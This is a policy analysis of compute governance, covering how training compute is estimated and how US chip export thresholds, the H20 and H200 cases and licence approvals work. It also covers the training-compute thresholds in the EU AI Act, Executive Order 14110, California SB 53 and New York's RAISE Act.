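# Compute governance through chip and workload controls: thresholds, custody and substitution

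## The resources behind an AI model and the points where law can control them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it runs on. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Both policies start from the fact that a finished AI model is software, which anyone who has it can copy, but making a leading one takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Very few companies can produce those chips.

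### What a model needs

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the weights. A program feeds in text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions, and it requires only the weights and suitable hardware.

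That hardware is usually measured in Nvidia H100s, although the H100 is no longer the company's newest AI processor. Besides fast arithmetic, the processor needs quick access to the model's weights, which it reads repeatedly as it works. The weights are therefore kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory in the same package as the processor. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that the best openly published models have weights of around 1 terabyte. Holding one of these models at full size therefore takes at least 13 H100s.

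In training, each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips must pool their results before the next step. The links between them, called the interconnect, are therefore as important as the chips. H100s in one server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own links, compared with 128 over the standard connection. When memory or the interconnect is too slow, processors sit idle. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a way to halt large training runs worldwide. They accept that memory and interconnect limit what a cluster can do, but find them too complex and variable to serve as a legal trigger.

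AI chips also need electricity, and an H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes behind a public database of AI models, multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. A hundred thousand H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, and a building with the permits and grid connection for that load.

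### Counting the computation

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. Laws use both the total FLOP in a training run and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse.

The first way to estimate a training total starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP needed per weight to train on one token. Making the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct each weight takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8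 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights on any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

The second way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, and most large runs now last two to four months.

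Take 1,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The peak speed needs some care. Nvidia's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk, and the footnote in another edition of the sheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains that such figures assume sparsity, a technique for skipping weights set to zero, and halve without it. The right figure for ordinary training is about 989 trillion. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

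1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

By the first formula, that is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took about twelve times as much compute. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, which would have taken about 68 days at 40% utilisation.

The formulas have different weaknesses for a regulator. The first requires the developer to disclose the model's design and the size of its dataset, both of which companies guard. Erben and colleagues prefer the second because it needs only chip-hours and utilisation, much of which a cloud provider could confirm. But it cannot separate two jobs running on the same chip, and it misses work done on hardware the developer does not control. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method the provider judges accurate to within 30%.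 The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so at equal utilisation the same chips can perform up to twice as many FLOP in the same three months.

Neither formula covers inference. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors for training but "only a few" to run afterwards. Serving millions of customers takes far more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which gave compute governance its standard argument, collected company estimates from around 2020 that put inference at 60% of Google's machine-learning energy and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud division. A government has some chance of noticing a company that serves the public, but would find it far harder to detect a small group running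 one stolen or downloaded model on two servers.

### From the chip designer to the developer

Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it. PNY's datasheet, *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, lists 80 billion transistors and a TSMC process tailored to Nvidia. For its most advanced chips, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Memory makers supply the HBM, and packaging firms can join it to the processor. Server builders then mount the processors, typically four or eight to a machine, and sell these servers to data-centre operators. A few developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres. Most rent computing power from a cloud company, so the firm that trains a model often never handles the chips.

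Law can apply at six points along this route. The first is the chip's specification, where the law can set a threshold for speed or memory above which a chip becomes a controlled item. The US measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The threshold itself doesn't prohibit anything, but it leads to a restriction at the sale, when an exporter has to obtain a licence for a particular destination or buyer.

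The next point of control after the sale is possession of the chips. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Access is separate from possession because whoever holds a chip can let someone else use it over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, long advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, since nothing was shipped to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the BIS rule of November 2026 that departs from that advice for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries.

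The remaining points of control are the training run and the weights. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to the total compute used in training, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an export control on the weights of advanced models, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

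Control generally gets harder further along this route. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips as they leave a handful of factories than to find chips already sold. But an export licence depends on what happens after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical mechanisms, lists the abilities that the US controls of 2022 and 2023 relied on: checking how a buyer used a chip, noticing its diversion through a third country, and stopping a restricted company from renting equivalent power or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls did not provide any of these abilities.

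### Why compute, and not data or talent

The argument for governing AI through compute assumes that compute affects what a model can do and that governments can control it. Sastry and colleagues support the first premise with scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and parameters grow. Developers have behaved as if this were true. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more.

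They name four properties to support the second premise. Compute is *detectable* because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses it is visible in satellite images. It is *excludable* because two users can't use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm this way, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while no comparable unit exists for the talent of a research team. The *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest.

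These properties are not equally reliable. Most large data centres contain ordinary servers, so finding one does not establish that it holds AI chips, or what those chips are doing. A chip's holder can exclude others from using it, but a government can do so only if the holder obeys, so it has more control over Microsoft's chips than over those of a smuggler's customer. The hardware is easier to quantify than its effects, and Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities.

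Supply chain concentration is the property most likely to fade. In August 2026, Barnett still found the supply chain extremely concentrated, including the makers of HBM. Ansari leaves concentration out of the basic properties and treats it as a shrinking opportunity. That seems the better classification, because concentration is only the industry's present state and export controls give China a reason to change it.

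### Denying rivals and overseeing developers

Governments use compute controls to deny access to chips or to oversee AI development, and these purposes call for different thresholds. The US chip rules are meant to deny access. BIS issued the first of them in October 2022 to counter China's acquisition of chips and supercomputer items that could further its military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Under the EU threshold and the reporting duties of Executive Order 14110, which are meant for oversight, a developer may build the model but has to notify the authorities, and may have to test it and manage its risks.

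Two American limits on the size of a group of chips differ by a factor of more than 130. The executive order's reporting duty began at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence above 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined figure for all the covered chips a restricted company gets access to. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so this limit is roughly 760 chips.

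Each limit suits its purpose. An overseer wants to reach a few companies and leave the others alone. Erben and colleagues think training thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A reporting threshold of 760 chips would cover many firms that are nowhere near building such models. An export limit of 100,000 chips would let a rival rent enough to train a frontier model, based on Barnett's range.

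Domestic regulation and export controls also rely on different measurements. A domestic developer keeps records and can face fines, so a regulator can ask for the FLOP total of a run and tolerate a margin of error, although Ansari notes that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. A rival state's laboratory will not file a report, so export controls have to rely on what an exporter can establish before shipping, mainly the speed of the hardware and the identity of the customer. But a cap on speed does not limit how long the chips can run, and 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after about thirteen months. Runs in this field take two to four months, so the cap would be a real handicap to a laboratory but would not prevent it from completing the run.

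The two purposes also give reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions as the technology advances. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues favour raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, then reviewing it regularly, to keep the duties focused on the leading models. Barnett wants thresholds that can stop dangerous models from existing anywhere, which is closer to denial, and argues that they must fall as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

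## Export thresholds on chips and memory

US law sets export limits that a company can check against a chip's specifications, which also helps designers make chips that stay within them. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted one attribute of AI chips after another, and Nvidia has responded with chips for China that are weaker in the restricted attribute but as good or better in others.

### How the law measures a chip

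The regulations define total processing performance as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Datasheets count each one as two operations, so the 2 in the formula lets an exporter use the datasheet speed directly. That speed must exclude any gain from sparsity. The bit length is that of the operation's longest input, and if a chip supports several precisions, the highest resulting TPP counts. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the bit length doubles its speed.

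The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in every leading manufacturing process. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density (TPP divided by area) is about 19.4. If the limit were on TPP alone, a designer could avoid it by dividing one large chip into several small ones for the buyer to link together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 4,000, but its density would still be about 19.4.

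| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 256 | 6.0 | 896 |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | 144 | 4.0 | not known |

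The figures for the A100, H100, H200 and MI325X are those advertised by the manufacturers. The figures for the H800, H20 and B30A, which Nvidia designed for China, are reported specifications, and the B30A's are the least certain.

### The H800 and the H20

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, then Nvidia's established data-centre chip, met both conditions. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, outside ordinary US jurisdiction, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its "foreign direct product" rules. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that these rules apply US law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools.

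The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by keeping a chip below one of the two thresholds. Nvidia cut the H800's links to 400 gigabytes a second and left its TPP at the H100's level, more than three times the TPP limit. Slower links make chips wait longer for data during training, but engineers can hide part of the delay by letting the chips calculate while data is in transit. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, Nvidia sold the H800 for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

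In its second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition on links and rewrote the definition around TPP and density. It presented the change partly as a simplification, after one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the original. The new upper band took in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For China these chips faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would normally refuse a licence. A lower band covered data-centre chips that met either of these tests:

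- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The H800 fell into the upper band. Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just short of the lower band on each test. Its TPP is 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400. If it uses a full-size H100 die, its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The density formula counts all the silicon on a logic die, including any that Nvidia has switched off, so slowing down a large die lowers both TPP and density.

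Neither measure includes memory. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, and it kept the 900-gigabyte-per-second links that the 2022 rule had targeted. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at up to 6.69 times the H20's speed in number formats used for AI, which agrees with the table. Yet IFP calculates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

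The H20's 20% advantage over the H100 in generating tokens depends on how an operator serves the model. To produce one token, a chip reads every active weight from memory but does only about 2 FLOP with each. For a single user, reading takes nearly all the time, and the H20 reads 19% faster than the H100. An operator serving many users can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. With 16-bit weights, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The H100 is faster beyond roughly 45 requests. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also read stored results for each user separately. The H20's advantage doesn't extend to processing a long prompt, which is mostly arithmetic.

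### Limits on memory, and on the H20

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule requires a licence for HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package, a limit low enough to cover every generation in production. BIS argued that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth that HBM provides. A Chinese company that designs its own processor still has to obtain this memory, and the leading suppliers are South Korean and American.

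The rule covers memory sold separately but, as IFP points out, not HBM already packaged with a processor. A memory maker needed a licence to sell stacks of HBM to a Chinese chip designer, while Nvidia could ship similar stacks to China inside H20s without one.

News of the plan to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked nearly six months early, which weakened the control further. IFP says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already described this risk in 2023, when it told companies asking for more notice of new controls that a six-month delay to the original rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components.

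In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 without changing any chip threshold. It used an end-use control that forbids unlicensed exports of many ordinary chips for a "supercomputer" in China, which the regulations define by the computing power within a limited space. IFP had argued that pending orders for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, very probably broke this rule. It calculated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could have complied only by spreading the chips over some 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 chips in each. IFP also pointed to a large model that Tencent had apparently trained on H20s, and estimated that the training would have taken at least four months on a legal cluster.

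This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody outside Tencent had counted the chips in one building. But companies gain so much from putting chips together that spreading them across 500 separate sites would have made little sense. *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the government told Nvidia the licence requirement addressed the *risk* of use in a Chinese supercomputer and would last "for the indefinite future". The requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

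In July, three months after restricting chip sales to China indefinitely, the administration said it would allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies might already be able to get equal or better chips, as Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين* reports. The US then approved limited quantities, and Chinese regulators told companies not to buy the chips.

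### The B30A

Nvidia's next proposal for China was the B30A, a reduced version of its flagship Blackwell chip, the B300. The B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would have one die and four stacks, with about half the performance at about half the price. President Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that halving a chip, as with the B30A, hardly restricts the buyer, who can order twice as many. It estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster of equal speed and memory bandwidth, a difference that Chinese subsidies could cover. The density test is meant for this case, because removing one of two identical dies halves the TPP but leaves the density unchanged. The B30A's density would be several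 times the 5.92 limit. IFP also says the chip would exceed the export thresholds more than 18 times over, which seems to refer to the lowest threshold, a TPP of 1,600. Its TPP would be about six times the 4,800 threshold.

The argument for selling the chip to China was that each Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre takes a sale from Huawei, which needs revenue and customers to improve its own chips. IFP replies that Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so its sales are limited by manufacturing. It adds that the Chinese government would reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever the US government allowed.

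The US lead in new computing power depends on how many chips go to China. IFP assumes that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, that US buyers will get three quarters of those that don't go to China, and that China will make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the US would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China (6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000). If Nvidia sold China the 26% share it had before the controls, the ratio would drop to about 4. In the most aggressive export scenario, China would gain slightly more than the US.

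The figure of 31 is sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production, and doubling that estimate would halve it. The scenarios with exports also depend on whether Beijing lets its companies buy the chips, though IFP expected any Chinese restrictions to be brief or partial. Still, the comparison supports IFP's main point that the total sold matters more than the power of each chip.

### The rule of January 2026

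Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, which is older than the B300 but matches the H100's full speed and has far more memory. The rule that followed, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are as close to the MI325X's specifications as the 2022 limits were to the A100's. The B30A meets the bandwidth limit but exceeds the TPP limit.

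IFP had proposed a memory bandwidth limit the previous April to bring finished chips like the H20 under control. The January rule thus added a bandwidth limit to the policy for finished chips, but uses it to decide which controlled chips get a more favourable review and leaves the control list unchanged. The rule sets no limit on memory capacity or links, though the exporter must report both.

The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in another country still faces the presumption of denial.

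An applicant must also meet a volume cap. Under the regulation, the combined TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed 50% of the combined TPP of that product shipped to US customers since it went on sale there. The rule's introduction states the cap in terms of shipments, which is equivalent if every unit has the same TPP. The cap makes it difficult for Nvidia to sell another China-only chip like the H800 or H20, because a chip with no US sales has a quota of zero.

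The quota can be large for a chip near the end of its product life. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, about 85% of them to US customers. The quota is half of those US sales, or 850,000 chips, and AMD's chips bring the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS puts China's own production for 2026 at 390,000, the average of two estimates that it considers very uncertain.

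The other conditions concern supply, testing and customers:

- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any US order or divert foundry capacity from US users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the US and confirm the chip's speed, memory and links.
- The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access, and must explain how it screens its own customers.
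- The exporter must list intended remote users from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test is the easiest of these to enforce because it is done in the United States before the chip leaves. CNAS considers the supply certificate nearly impossible to give honestly, because TSMC and the main HBM makers already had more orders than they could fill. It also calls the customer conditions unrealistic, because they depend on companies like Alibaba reporting on users whom the Chinese government may want them to serve. That objection is hard to answer because BIS has no inspectors in these companies' data centres.

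Trump used a separate proclamation to impose the 25% charge he had announced, as an import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. The BIS rule does not include the charge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan must enter the US for testing before they can go to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. CNAS suggests that collecting the tariff may be one purpose of the testing requirement.

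### What BIS approved and what China received

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licences for AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026.

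EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. The repeated number looks like a cap on what each buyer can get from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such cap.

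AMD's share is hard to reconcile with the volume cap. These three licences alone cover 225,000 chips, which Outlook India identifies as MI325Xs, but CNAS's estimate of AMD's worldwide sales implies a quota of about 31,000. Either AMD had sold far more in the US than CNAS assumed, or BIS approved more than the cap allowed AMD to ship at the time. CNAS had warned in January that the administration could approve exports above the cap.

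Critics focused on the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which account for about 31% of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

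Most of the approved sales had not happened. The published tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Chinese customers in December 2025 that it hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. By May it had delivered none, according to Outlook India, citing Reuters. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China.

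The Chinese government's own restrictions are part of the explanation. CNAS cites reports from January that Chinese customs officers were turning H200s away and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Although the 879,000 figure is good evidence of what Washington was willing to allow, it is therefore poor evidence of how much computing power China gained.

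### Where to set the limit

The simplest policy is a fixed limit, which exporters can plan for and officials can apply without judging each buyer. If the limit stays the same while American chips improve, the gap between the United States and China grows. CNAS similarly argues that a fixed quantity of exports would matter less over time, because US computing power has roughly tripled each year. The weakness of a fixed limit is that designers can meet the published number and improve whatever it leaves out, as they did with the H800 and H20.

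Fixed limits also have a commercial cost. A member of Congress told BIS of one company's complaint that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace the American products that the first rule excluded.

After the administration reopened H20 sales, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, proposed setting the export limit just above the best chip that China can make in large numbers, Tom's Hardware reports. The limit would rise as China's chips improved, so American companies could compete for Chinese customers without selling them anything much better than they could buy at home. Moolenaar argued that the H20 was far above that level, especially in memory. Lutnick had defended the sales by saying that China could already get chips as good.

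The disagreement is partly about which attribute to compare. IFP's figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C has several times the H20's processing speed but less memory bandwidth. The disagreement is also about what China can make for itself, because the Huawei chips that analysts had taken apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory from before the controls tightened. A moving limit would need a reliable official estimate of Chinese production and would rise whenever Huawei improved. It would also need a cap on quantity. Moolenaar himself wrote in December 2025 that aggregate computing power would drive progress in AI, as The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports.

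Supporters of open sales want to keep Chinese developers on American hardware. Trump said that H200 exports would reduce demand for Chinese chips and help US companies stay ahead. His administration also says that H200s are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The argument for open sales has some force because Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's software.

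The age of a chip matters little to a buyer who can't get enough of any kind, and the H200 matches the H100 in speed. The plan also assumes that Beijing will let its companies become dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. China's response to both the H20 and the H200 suggests it won't, at least while it is trying to build up Huawei.

Mast's proposed AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress before allowing sales of AI chips to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block those sales. The draft applies to any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). That threshold would need a careful definition, since the H20 has low TPP but high memory bandwidth.

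## Legal thresholds on training compute and the reports they produce

Export limits apply to chips, which a laboratory can test before they leave the country, while domestic laws on advanced AI apply mainly to training runs, which few people outside the company see. A developer may still train a model using more than a set number of FLOP, but must disclose information to a government or the public.

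The thresholds in use range from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^23 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in almost ten months and 10^26 in eight years. To finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three months, a developer needs about 32,500 H100s at the same utilisation.

### What each threshold triggers

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order separately required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, but only if their networking also exceeded 100 gigabits a second, as Ansari records.

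The cluster threshold was too high to serve as a check on the model threshold. A cluster at the threshold, about 100,000 H100s, could finish a 10^26 run in a month. A developer willing to wait three months would need a third as many chips and would not have to report the cluster, so the government would probably learn of the run only if the developer declared it.

BIS proposed a detailed rule in September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. The rule would also have raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which wilfully refusing to give information is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. BIS had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order.

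The EU has two tiers. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model without giving a compute threshold, so the lower tier comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

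The Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption no longer applies to it. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safeguards to do so. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

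California's SB 53 applies from a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law's text, available in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires every "frontier developer" to publish a short report with each new model. The developer must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

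A frontier developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year has heavier duties. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The revenue test exempts small companies from these duties, but it would also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold very little.

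Illinois, in SB 315, and New York, in the RAISE Act, have also taken this approach. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by their spending on compute. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul replaced that test with California's revenue test. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

| Law | Compute threshold | Dates | Maximum penalty |
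|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 per model; 10^20 a second per cluster | October 2023 to January 2025 | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 (guideline); 10^25 for systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million revenue | From 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
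| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU dates have an exception. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What counts towards the total

The amount of compute that counts toward a legal threshold depends on which training steps the law includes, because developers rarely train a model in one run. They test designs at small scale, train the main model on a large body of text (pre-training), and then train it further on examples or on its own scored attempts. They may also use other models to generate part of the training data.

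The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If the developer merges existing weights into a new model or starts from them, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changed the model's parameters.

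The Commission leaves out several items that can be large:

- experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned, including failed attempts at synthetic data
- tests of the finished model
- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a method called distillation
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

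A developer that abandons a large run and starts again therefore counts only the second run, unless it reuses something from the first. Excluding the abandoned run is reasonable when the count is meant to measure what a model can do, though the same count would be a poor measure of what a laboratory can afford.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on how the rules treat synthetic data. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens written by a parent model with 500 billion active parameters. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 10^24 FLOP in all. The compute used to train the parent does not count, so the total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold.

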